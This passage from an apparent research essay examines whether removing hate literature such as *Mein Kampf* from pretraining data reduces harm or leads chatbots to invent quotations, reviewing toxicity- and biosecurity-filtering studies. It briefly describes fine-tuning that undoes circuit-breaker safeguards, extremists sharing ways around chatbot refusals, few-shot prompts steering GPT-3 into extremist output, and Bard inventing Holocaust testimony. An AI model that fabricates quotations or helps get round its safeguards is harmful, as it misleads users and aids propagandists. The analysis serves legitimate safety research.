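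Missing knowledge was still the larger cause of errors. On one of the two question sets, Llama never gave the right answer to 30.6% of the questions. It had consistent knowledge of the answers to 66%, and with ordinary instructions it got 5.2% of those wrong, or about 3.4% of all the questions. That makes roughly nine errors from missing knowledge for every error on a question it had the knowledge to answer. The answers were at most five tokens long, and a model has many more chances to make a mistake in a long quotation.

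If a chatbot misquotes *Mein Kampf* once, its developer has not necessarily removed the book from the training data. A researcher would have to ask for the same passage repeatedly and in different ways. If some answers contain the correct wording, the model has learned it but sometimes fails to produce it. If the wording changes each time, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did, the model is probably guessing.

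### What happens after a text is removed

The argument that deleting data leads a model to invent text appears most directly in writing on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effects of particular training data from a finished model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, say that an unlearned model should be compared with one retrained from scratch without the data. Filtering a text out before pretraining also produces a model trained without it.

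They consider the objection to this standard that the retrained model may give plausible but false answers because it lacks the evidence in the deleted data. They credit the point to Yuan and colleagues (2025) and accept it, calling such errors "an expected consequence of removing information". In their view, unlearning is a claim about what influenced a model and does not guarantee that the model will be accurate.

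This argument supports the worry, but Yoon and colleagues did not measure how often such a model invents things. They also note that the model may still answer correctly from duplicates, paraphrases or other sources in the remaining data, as happened with famous quotations in the experiments with deleted snippets.

Some unlearning methods train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the deleted material, but filtering before pretraining only removes the text. The model gets no signal that the text of *Mein Kampf* is missing, and it still learns from the remaining data that the book exists and that people quote it.

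Filtering out a book would make a model invent more quotations only if the model would otherwise have quoted correctly or abstained. Neither is certain for most of *Mein Kampf*, since models that fail to recite a book often write convincing substitutes. A model trained on a few copies of each translation might invent passages almost as often as one trained on none. Filtering probably matters most for passages that a model would have memorized from the book but that other writers rarely quote.

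Partial knowledge might also change the kind of error. A model that has partly memorized a passage by Hitler tends to alter the wording but keep some of his words in the right order, while a model that has only read about the passage has to make up the wording. Altered quotations are probably harder to catch than invented ones, so knowing more of the text does not necessarily make a wrong quotation less harmful.

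### Invented testimony about Nazi crimes

An example in the 2024 UNESCO report comes close to the concern that partial knowledge leads a model to invent quotations. Bard had evidently learned about the massacres and what testimony sounds like, and it produced witness statements that nobody had made.

But the example doesn't show that a filter was to blame. Much testimony about the Holocaust sits in archives, on tape or in languages that make up a small part of most corpora, so a model may never have been trained on it. A quality filter could have removed a transcript for its poor formatting, or the transcript could have appeared only once, too rarely for the model to recall it. Google has not released Bard's training data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

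Chatbots also misquote text that they can look up, as the news assistants in the EBU and BBC study did. In *HALLUHARD*, web search reduced the share of unsupported claims by Claude Opus 4.5, but only to nearly 30%. If models make such errors with the source available, a model trained on every surviving Nazi text would still invent some quotations about Nazism.

Researchers comparing models trained with and without the primary texts would have to count abstentions, altered quotations and invented quotations separately. A model that abstained on every passage and a model that invented every passage would both score zero for accuracy, so a single accuracy score would hide the difference that matters most to the teacher.

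## What changed when models were trained without toxic or dangerous text?

Nobody has yet published a comparison of models trained with and without the Nazi texts, but researchers have made similar comparisons with other material. Models trained on less toxic text wrote less abuse, but they were also worse at recognising it. Models trained without papers on dangerous biology knew much less about that subject, with little effect on their other knowledge. These results suggest that filtering may be more reliable at stopping models from reproducing exact quotations than at stopping them from writing hateful text.

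### Less toxic text, less toxic output

The 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, whose filters appeared earlier, went on to train models on the filtered text. The researchers filtered C4 at five toxicity thresholds, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered data. They tested three abilities:

- **Toxic output.** Each model continued a set of prompts many times, and Perspective scored the continuations.
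- **Recognising toxicity.** Each model received further training on labelled examples of offensive text and then classified new ones.
- **Answering questions.** Each model answered questions from about 30 existing collections, most of which had nothing to do with toxicity.

The table shows the average change from the unfiltered model.

| Perspective threshold | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
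|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | no change | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter cut toxic output by about half. When given a toxic prompt, the unfiltered model had an 85% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 55% for the most heavily filtered model.

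The loss in recognition was largest on difficult examples. On ToxiGen, a collection of subtle statements about minorities, the strictest filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the last round of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The further training on labelled examples did not make up for the missing text. A content moderator would be better served by the opposite filter, since the model that recognised toxicity best was trained on a corpus with its *least* toxic 8% removed.

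The researchers caution that the question-answering losses may come from having less training data. Two of their other results suggest that the kind of text removed also matters. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 1.7%. Removing books from the Pile, only 7% of that corpus, lowered them by 2.7%. The strictest toxicity filter caused the same drop by removing 39% of C4.

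The word list used to filter C4 removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 26%. The Perspective classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, did better. It removed 24% of the data and cut toxic output by 35%, with the same loss in the model's ability to recognize toxic text. Quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, so filtering only for quality may make the problem slightly worse.

One weakness of the study is that it used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to grade the models' output. The results therefore show that the filtered models wrote less text that Perspective scores as toxic, which is mostly insults, threats and obscenity. Perspective could easily miss a calm antisemitic argument in the style of *Mein Kampf*, both in the corpus and in a model's answers, so the true reduction in hateful output could be smaller than 52%.

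### Adding hateful text on purpose

Later training or other techniques can make a pretrained model less toxic, so its toxicity after those steps is what matters to users. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining data makes a model's toxicity easier to reduce later.

Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on the same C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Because every version trained on the same amount of C4, a loss of clean data can't explain the differences between them.

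As expected, the models that had only been pretrained became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, at least up to 20%. The researchers then tried to suppress the toxicity, mainly through steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen trait while it writes. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of training after pretraining in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

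Both techniques can damage a model's general ability, so a fair comparison uses models with similar damage. The last column of this table shows how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, and lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | 4chan share | Toxicity on ToxiGen (0–100) | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (0–100) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
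| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

On the ToxiGen prompts, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was much less toxic after treatment than the clean model. On the other set of prompts, its advantage was modest with weak steering, and at a prediction error of about 2.87 the clean model was slightly less toxic. DPO worked far better on the 4chan model in both tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reduced toxicity much more in the 4chan model, but left it only slightly less toxic than the clean one.

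Li and colleagues attribute the result to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so some concepts overlap. If a model rarely encounters toxic text, its representation of toxicity may overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity will disturb those too. Training on more examples of toxic text gives the model a more distinct representation of toxicity.

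The researchers found some support for this in a tiny artificial model, where adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with other patterns. In Olmo-1B, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual components. The classifiers were on average only about 1 percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on clean data, but the number of components that were especially good at the task also grew.

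When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The researchers trained only two models at each level, on 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they say that other developers would have to find their own best share. They still call their work a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is too strong a claim for models of this size.

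The finding also gives little reason to keep *Mein Kampf* in pretraining data. At the 10% level, the models trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of forum posts, thousands of times the length of Hitler's book. Including or removing a handful of hateful books from a corpus of several trillion tokens would probably have very little effect on how clearly a model represents the concept of hatred.

### Removing dangerous biology

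Filtering out a body of technical knowledge has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tried to remove biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon, using questions and papers that are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge.

Both filters started with a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Flagged documents were either removed immediately or sent to a classifier. The "strong" filter used only the list, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the final part, where it kept nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. Each filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, which avoids the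 problem Longpre and colleagues had with shrinking data.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions, after discarding those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it the options together, and took the most probable answer as its choice.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
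|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

Both filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version. The weak filter did not measurably reduce general ability. The model trained with it had a higher average score, but almost all of the increase came from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

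The knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, but the models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, to an unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to break that protection.

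The teacher cannot easily tell whether a chatbot lacks a passage or is withholding it. Circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, while filtering prevents the model from learning it. If a developer had successfully filtered out a passage of *Mein Kampf*, rephrasing the request or removing the chatbot's safeguards would not produce the real wording.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a Claude model wrote from summaries of biology papers. According to EleutherAI's blog summary, the filtered model was close to random guessing without the paper's summary and close to the unfiltered model with it. A model that never trained on *Mein Kampf* could therefore probably answer questions about a page that a teacher pasted in. The researchers did not test whether a filtered model could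 copy a supplied page word for word.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment and found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models with and without the filter on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose.

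Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50% when the options were shown and 84% when they were not. We can't tell from these percentages whose filter was better, because the two teams used different questions and models. But the results do show that a model described as "filtered" may have anywhere from slightly less knowledge to almost none.

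Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy on test documents can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier was a large Claude model with written instructions. When they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents in their accuracy test were too unlike real training data. A hate filter with a good test score could fail in the same way on a 1930s translation.

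The filters used for commercial models are harder to evaluate. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text before training, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they measured the effect.

### Is knowledge easier to filter out than hatred?

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their results seemed to conflict with research on toxicity. Filtering had left their models with a lasting gap in their knowledge of biology, but Li and colleagues had found that toxicity was harder to suppress in models trained on clean data, and another team had found that filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

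O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works well against knowledge but poorly against propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. A propensity needs no exact information. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words and a general understanding of how people talk. But it can learn a precise technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning the fact. O'Brien and colleagues did not run an experiment that filtered both toxic text and dangerous technical text from the same corpus.

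*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support, though it studied a different propensity. The researchers tried to improve models' behavior both by removing text about AI and by adding artificial documents with positive examples. Once they had added those documents, filtering improved behavior only marginally, if at all. This suggests that deletion is not the most effective way to change how a model tends to behave, though it doesn't show that filtering would have been useless without the added documents.

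O'Brien and colleagues wrote about biology, so applying the hypothesis to hate literature is an inference. The exact wording of a page of *Mein Kampf* is very precise knowledge. If nobody quotes the page, only copies of the book contain it, so deleting them should remove it completely. Hatred of Jews is a propensity, and a model can pick up its vocabulary and arguments from forum posts, news reports and historical accounts. Filtering could therefore be more reliable at preventing a model from reciting the page than at preventing it from expressing hatred of Jews.

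A model trained on filtered data could probably still imitate Hitler's themes and tone as well, since it can learn them from commentary, and that combination could lead it to invent quotations.

The strongest objection is that, judging by two results, filtering suppressed a propensity more than it suppressed knowledge. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter cut toxic output, which is a propensity, by 52%, while Anthropic's filter removed only a third of the dangerous knowledge its model had beyond chance.

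I would not dismiss this, but the comparison leaves out how much text each filter removed. Longpre and colleagues had to discard 39% of their data to halve toxic output, and discarding 5% reduced it by only 9%. O'Brien and colleagues discarded less than a tenth of their documents, and their model's score on the harder biology test fell to the level of guessing. Toxicity seems to be spread thinly across much of the web, whereas specialist knowledge is concentrated. Longpre and colleagues also tested models straight after pretraining, while the hypothesis is mainly about what happens when someone later trains a model or tries to manipulate it. Their result therefore shows that filtering can weaken a propensity if it removes a lot of data, but not that the effect lasts.

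The inference also depends on the filter catching the text, which held for biology but may not hold for *Mein Kampf*. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from the papers they wanted to remove, while a general toxicity filter may let a long political treatise through. In that case, the model would retain both the book's wording and its hatred.

The other condition concerns commentary. *Deep Ignorance* removed any biology document that contained two listed terms, including news articles about papers, so the filtered models lost much of the surrounding discussion too. Hate filters are more likely to leave much of the writing about *Mein Kampf* in the corpus. Famous lines would then survive in quotation, contrary to the simple version of the inference. The title would also appear often in the training data, which may make the model less likely to abstain. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence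 that filtering can remove knowledge, but its models were not in the situation that seems most likely to produce false quotations.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have removed a historical or hateful work from a corpus, trained a model on the rest and asked the model to quote the work. Two studies from 2026 examined hate and filtering in detail but did not train any models.

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, the open corpus behind the Olmo models. The two newest language models they used as detectors flagged between 150 and 241 documents that a further automated check also classified as extremist, or roughly one in a thousand. They estimate that the whole corpus contains hundreds of thousands of such documents. An expert read 30 of the flagged texts and classified ten as extremist and six as hate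 speech without a recognisable extremist message. Four were news articles. None of the 30 was longer than about four pages, so the expert's review provides no evidence about complete books. Nikolaev and Mattheis call it an open question whether developers should remove such material or keep it with proper context.

For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to weigh the harm of keeping each of 500 web sentences against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed about them, so the percentage would probably be lower in a random sample of flagged text.

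*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a model completed passages deleted from its training data. The researchers picked 1,000 passages that a partly trained Olmo model with 1 billion parameters could complete word for word. They replaced the training text that contained these passages with other text, then tracked how many the new model could still complete as training went on. The design is close to what the question about *Mein Kampf* requires, but many of the memorized passages were software licences and standard paragraphs from websites.

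Each study leaves a different part of the question unanswered:

- Longpre and colleagues scored their models' output for toxicity, not for whether any quotation in it was real. A fabricated sentence from Hitler and a genuine one could get the same score.
- Li and colleagues had models trained with and without the same 4chan posts, but they did not report whether the models could recite those posts.
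- O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues relied on questions with a fixed set of answers. The tests counted one of those answers as the model's choice every time, so they could not show whether a model without the knowledge would abstain or make something up.
- *Train Once, Answer All* counted exact completions. That measures whether wording survives deletion, but not what a chatbot would tell a user who asked for it.
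- Nikolaev and Mattheis and Stranisci and colleagues examined what corpora contain and what filters flag, but not how either affects a model's answers.

Testing existing chatbots would not show how filtering affects verbatim recall, because developers change several things at once. For its Beam model, Reflection filtered the corpus, then also trained a separate version for safety and merged its behaviour into the final model. If Beam failed to quote *Der Stürmer*, either step could be the cause, or the newspaper might never have been in the crawl.

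## What harm does removing hate literature prevent?

Filtering can prevent real harm, but removing old books such as *Mein Kampf* probably prevents very little of it. Filtering is likely to help more when it removes ordinary online abuse, which teaches a model how people insult each other, and the manifestos of recent attackers, which can inspire further attacks.

### The case for filtering

Filtering most clearly helps people who never asked for hateful text, such as someone who wants help with a short story and gets a slur or a conspiracy theory in the answer. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filter roughly halved toxic output. Nikolaev and Mattheis describe a slower danger, that extremist writers and their main works will come to seem normal if a model keeps mentioning them without proper commentary. One of the 30 documents their expert read was an attempt to make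 extreme ideas look mainstream. People who write such texts often take care not to break platform rules.

Attackers also imitate one another. The Buffalo gunman's document cites the Christchurch attacker as a motivation, according to an assessment released by the Classification Office (2022). The Christchurch manifesto mentions similar documents by killers its author admired. New Zealand's Royal Commission on the mosque shootings discussed one of these older texts at length, the "Oslo Manifesto" of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 (the Classification Office's *Oslo Manifesto Notice of Decision* (2021)). All these documents spread as ordinary files, without language models. Although a website can take a file down, a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

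Filtering also doesn't rely on a chatbot refusing requests. Nikolaev and Mattheis cite research from 2024 on far-right users who get around chatbots' safeguards and share their methods. If a company publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, anyone can retrain the model until it stops refusing. In biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did not easily learn the missing material later.

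That result may not carry over to manifestos, because the people most likely to put one back into a model already have the file. Restoring a manifesto also takes much less training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology with about 300 million tokens of papers, while the Christchurch manifesto is 74 pages long. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a collection of full-length manifestos in 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*). So filtering may well stop a curious teenager with a downloaded model from getting the text, but it would hardly delay an organised group.

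Removing hate literature may make models worse at recognising extremism. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the coded language used in extremist communities, found that further training on posts from extremist platforms made models better at detecting radical and toxic content. But a developer can leave such posts out of a public chatbot's pretraining data and still use them to train a separate detection program. The study likewise restricted access to its models and data to verified researchers who agreed to use them responsibly.

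### What extremists do with language models

In the GPT-2 experiment, the model needed extra training to produce extremist text. It then answered most prompts with convincingly radical text, but everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse tested its successor, GPT-3, which needed no extra training. Given a few posts or paragraphs in the prompt, it continued in the same style. It wrote imitation threads from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, and produced antisemitic text in Russian from instructions in English. To avoid picking only the best results, the researchers used the first or second attempt at each prompt.

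In one test, researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and it gave neutral and mostly accurate answers. When they put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view at the top of the prompt, it gave a believer's answers to the same questions. The added pairs changed the attitude expressed in the answers without changing the model's underlying knowledge.

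GPT-3 is long out of date, but the experiment still raises a problem for filtering, because removing hateful text from the training data doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. The filtered biology models could work from a summary, and a model trained without the Christchurch manifesto could presumably imitate a page of it that a user pasted in.

In 2024, violent extremists used generative AI to create and spread propaganda and hate speech, according to *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, eucrim's summary of the EU police agency's annual terrorism report. According to Threat Beat's *Europol warns of online cult communities and unprecedented levels of AI-generated propaganda*, which quotes the same report, the problem is greatest on the far right. Europol thinks the speed of production helps extremists evade moderation, and notes that they sometimes share the results in several languages.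 The Council of Europe lists generative AI as the newest technology in radicalisation and recruitment, but finds that the use of new technology varies widely between groups.

Some militants use chatbots for practical tasks. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* reports that researchers at a Cambridge University programme found members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, using mainstream chatbots for purposes including planning operations. Nikolaev and Mattheis also cite a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that popular chatbots assist users who are planning violence.

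Extremists can use a model to write, translate and plan, none of which requires it to recite an existing text. A recruiter who wants a page of *Mein Kampf* can copy it from a website and avoid the errors a model might make. A model is more useful to him for turning the book's ideas into 50 short posts about this week's news. Removing the book from the training data would probably not prevent that, because the model could still learn the ideas from commentary.

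The reports are better evidence that extremists use these tools than that the tools make them more successful. Extremists were producing propaganda in several languages long before 2024, and the number of AI-generated posts does not show how many people those posts persuaded. Still, even a small effect could matter, because some of the audience is very young. Lithuania's State Security Department considers it almost certain that terrorist propaganda on social networks and gaming platforms will draw minors into terrorism in Europe.

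### What the law covers

Extremist speech is not in itself illegal in the United States, so an American developer faces little legal risk there for including *Mein Kampf* in a corpus. Germany, the European Union and New Zealand have stricter rules, though lawmakers did not write any of them with training data in mind.

Under Section 130 of the German Criminal Code (2018), inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group in a way that could disturb the public peace carries three months to five years in prison. Spreading inciting material carries up to three years in prison or a fine. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* sets out an exception to the ban on Nazi symbols for purposes such as civic education, art, research, teaching and reporting. Section 130 applies the same exception to spreading inciting material, so a history teacher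 can put a passage from *Der Stürmer* on a handout. It is much less clear whether the exception would cover a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot will recite the passage to anyone who asks.

German law has never banned *Mein Kampf* outright. After the war, the state of Bavaria held the copyright and used it to block reprints until the copyright expired at the end of 2015. Members of parliament asked the federal government what would happen after that, and it answered in *Umgang mit rassistisch-antisemitischen Hetzschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2013). The Federal Court of Justice had ruled that an unaltered reprint is not illegal propaganda against the constitution, because Hitler wrote the book before the constitution existed. A new preface, or even a new cover, could change that. The government knew of no published ruling on whether distributing an unaltered reprint counts as incitement.

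In a later case, BGH (2025), the Federal Court of Justice upheld the incitement convictions of two people who had stored and shipped books for a far-right publisher, but returned the case to the lower court for resentencing. Police had seized 53,617 printed works from their warehouse, and the lower court found inciting content in at least 34,770 of them, across 78 titles. The publisher's list included an edition of *Mein Kampf* without commentary, but it consisted mostly of other antisemitic, Nazi and Holocaust-denying works, so the convictions do not mean that every sale of such an edition is a crime.

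The closest guidance on training data is a 2020 report on audiobooks by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), *Rechtliche Bewertung von volksverhetzenden Hörbüchern im Internet und Hinweisen auf sie*. It explains that merely writing an inciting text is not an offence under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, but putting it online is, even if nobody opens it. By analogy, a company that keeps an inciting book in a private corpus is probably at less legal risk than one that publishes the corpus for download. A public chatbot that recites the book looks more like publication than storage. No court seems to have ruled on any of these situations.

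The research service also says that a company hosting other people's files is generally not liable for inciting content it doesn't know about. A developer would find it harder to use that defence because it assembles the corpus itself, although it rarely knows exactly what is in its trillions of tokens.

Being based abroad is not a reliable defence either. In 2000, the Federal Court of Justice applied German law to an Australian citizen who had posted Holocaust denial on a foreign server, reasoning that people in Germany could read it and it could disturb the peace there (*Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet*, 2000). In 2020, the research service said it was disputed which country's law applies in such cases.

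The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, requires hosting services to remove such content within an hour of receiving an order from a national authority. It covers material that incites terrorism, including by glorifying attacks, and exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research. The Christchurch manifesto fits that definition far better than *Mein Kampf*. But the regulation applies to services that store users' content and make it available to the public. That doesn't cover a private training corpus, and it is unsettled whether it could cover a chatbot's answers.

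New Zealand has the simplest rule, which makes it illegal to have or share a copy of the Christchurch manifesto, according to an official notice published by Scoop, *Christchurch attack video footage and document has been banned in NZ* (2019). A company would therefore need an exemption to keep the file in a corpus there. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model that can recite the manifesto counts as a copy.

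The Classification Office stated that it banned the text because it calls for murder, suggests targets and could inspire imitators, not because it is hate speech or politically extreme. The office accepted that researchers and reporters could have good reasons to read the text. They must apply individually, because the office decided that allowing access to them as a group might create uncertainty and weaken the ban.

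Laws like these may affect training data before any filter does. Nikolaev and Mattheis's expert found one news story about jihadist terrorism among the 30 documents, but no jihadist texts. One possible reason is that online platforms follow official lists of terrorist organisations, most of them jihadist, and remove those groups' material before a crawler can collect it. Thirty documents are too few to establish this, and the websites behind the corpus may have carried little jihadist material to begin with.

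Filtering lowers a developer's legal risk from particular texts, especially the manifestos, but it does not protect the developer if the chatbot writes a new paragraph that incites hatred.

### If the book is a search away

An obvious objection is that a chatbot that recites *Mein Kampf* does no additional harm, because anyone can find the book online in a minute. People who want Nazi literature are also willing to go to some trouble for it. The publisher in the German case received 24,123 orders in just under two years and took in about €445,000.

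Supporters of filtering can reply that ease of access matters. The Classification Office wanted its ban to keep people who are vulnerable to radicalisation from having "easy access" to the manifesto, though it did not expect the ban to make the text disappear. The office thought the text would probably not persuade most adults, but worried about the few it might. A vulnerable person who finds the manifesto through a search engine still has to open the file and read it, and the office noted that reading 74 pages takes some effort. A chatbot can pick out the most stirring paragraph and translate it, and can do the same for a great many other people.

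It can also supply a script for other media. In March 2026, Europol coordinated an operation against terrorist propaganda on audio platforms. Audio is harder to moderate than images because moderators have to understand the language and context (Riehle (2026), in *Europol Coordinates Largest Action Against Audio-Based Terrorist Propaganda*).

Another harm is that a model can recite a passage without a critical edition's notes, to a reader who hasn't had to explain why he wants it. The Bavarian State Library, by contrast, lets readers consult its Nazi works only if they can show an academic purpose, as Kellner (2017) describes in *Nationalsozialistisches Schrifttum in der Bayerischen Staatsbibliothek nach 1945 und heute*.

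This reply is partly right, but most of it concerns things a chatbot can do with any text. It can select from, translate or read aloud a page that a user pastes in, even if the page wasn't in its training data. A chatbot can also add an explanation to a passage, which a pirated copy of *Mein Kampf* lacks. The reply is strongest for texts that are hard to find, so the three main kinds of hate literature need separate treatment.

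### Three texts under one rule

The harm that a developer prevents by making recital impossible depends on three quantities:

harm prevented ≈ number of requests × chance that the model would recite the text × harm beyond what the same reader would get elsewhere

If any of these quantities is close to zero, removing the text prevents almost no harm. Nobody has measured them for hate literature, so the entries below are judgements.

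| | *Mein Kampf* | An ordinary article in *Der Stürmer* | *The Great Replacement* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that recital adds | Small | Very small | Possibly serious, through a few readers |
| Who needs the exact words | Teachers, historians, people checking a quotation | A few historians and lawyers | Moderators, investigators, researchers, reporters |
| Where else to find them | Libraries, bookshops, many websites | Archives and scattered scans | Files that still circulate, though New Zealanders need an exemption |

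For *Mein Kampf*, the last quantity in the formula is tiny because the reader can get the book elsewhere. For the *Stürmer* article, the chance of recital is close to zero because a model would rarely memorize a text that appears once or twice in its training data. Few users request the article, either. The manifesto is the only one of the three texts with no obviously negligible quantity. It is recent, its author wrote it to be copied, and some of its readers may be looking for an example to follow.

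Suppose a developer removes every document that promotes hatred of a group. This rule works as intended for the manifesto. People who need the exact wording can get it in other ways, and they would be unwise to rely on a chatbot's memory anyway. For *Mein Kampf*, the rule prevents little harm and removes whatever ability the model had to give the teacher an accurate passage beyond the famous lines. For *Der Stürmer*, it barely changes what the model can recite, but the model may still lose some knowledge of what the paper printed in a given week, which few other writers describe.

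A real filter might also rank these texts in the wrong order. *Der Stürmer* is probably the most openly abusive of the three, so a toxicity classifier that can read German would give it a high score. The manifesto is harder to judge. It opens with Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night", so a classifier that reads only the first page would be scoring that poem. It also includes a poem by William Ernest Henley at the start of its conclusion, as well as jokes and internet memes that, in the Classification Office's view, serve to mislead outsiders.

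The formula leaves out how hateful text affects a model's general behaviour. This effect is the best reason for filtering, but three documents among billions would hardly change a model's behaviour.

### When the quotation is false

If removing a text leads a chatbot to invent passages from it, those passages can also harm people. Holocaust deniers already rely heavily on quotation. The German research service describes a book that the country's review board for media harmful to young people put on its restricted list in 2018. According to the board, the author poses as an unprejudiced researcher and uses a large number of quotations to make readers doubt established facts about the Second World War. A writer like that could quote an invented passage that makes the Nazis look better, or expose one as false that makes them look worse and tell his readers that historians forge their evidence.

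The second use is probably more dangerous, because the denier would be right about that one passage. Bard invented witnesses to Holocaust massacres, and a denier could easily have used them this way. There is no well-documented case of a denier building a campaign on a chatbot's false quotation, so this remains a prediction, but such a campaign wouldn't need many examples.

Courts face a different risk, which is that a quotation used as evidence may be invented. In the 2025 case, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a judgment need not reproduce every inciting book in full. The lower court could give each title, state how many copies the police had found, and quote word for word the passages it considered criminal. The finding about each book then depends largely on the quoted passages. If a lawyer or an expert witness had taken an invented passage from a chatbot, the finding about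 that book would be open to challenge.

Invented quotations could also mislead moderators. If a moderator asks a chatbot for typical lines from the manifesto and adds an invented one to a list of forbidden phrases, the platform will search for words the attacker never wrote and may miss the ones he did.

Hate literature can itself be a source of false quotations, so removing it sometimes helps. The Christchurch manifesto includes a version of Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Beginnings" with "English" changed to "Saxon" throughout. Far-right groups circulate this version as "The Wrath of the Awakened Saxon". A model trained on many of their pages might give it to a user who asks for Kipling's poem. Filtering out those pages would help the model quote Kipling accurately, even if it made the model less accurate when quoting Hitler.

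An invented passage may also be useful to the people that filtering is supposed to hinder. If a chatbot can't recite *Mein Kampf* but can imitate it, a request for a quotation produces new propaganda attributed to Hitler. Software that looks for copies of known texts won't recognise it. An extremist who wants Hitler's support for a present-day cause might even prefer the invented passage, since the real book was published in the 1920s and doesn't cover current events.

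## What can be done instead of deleting the texts?

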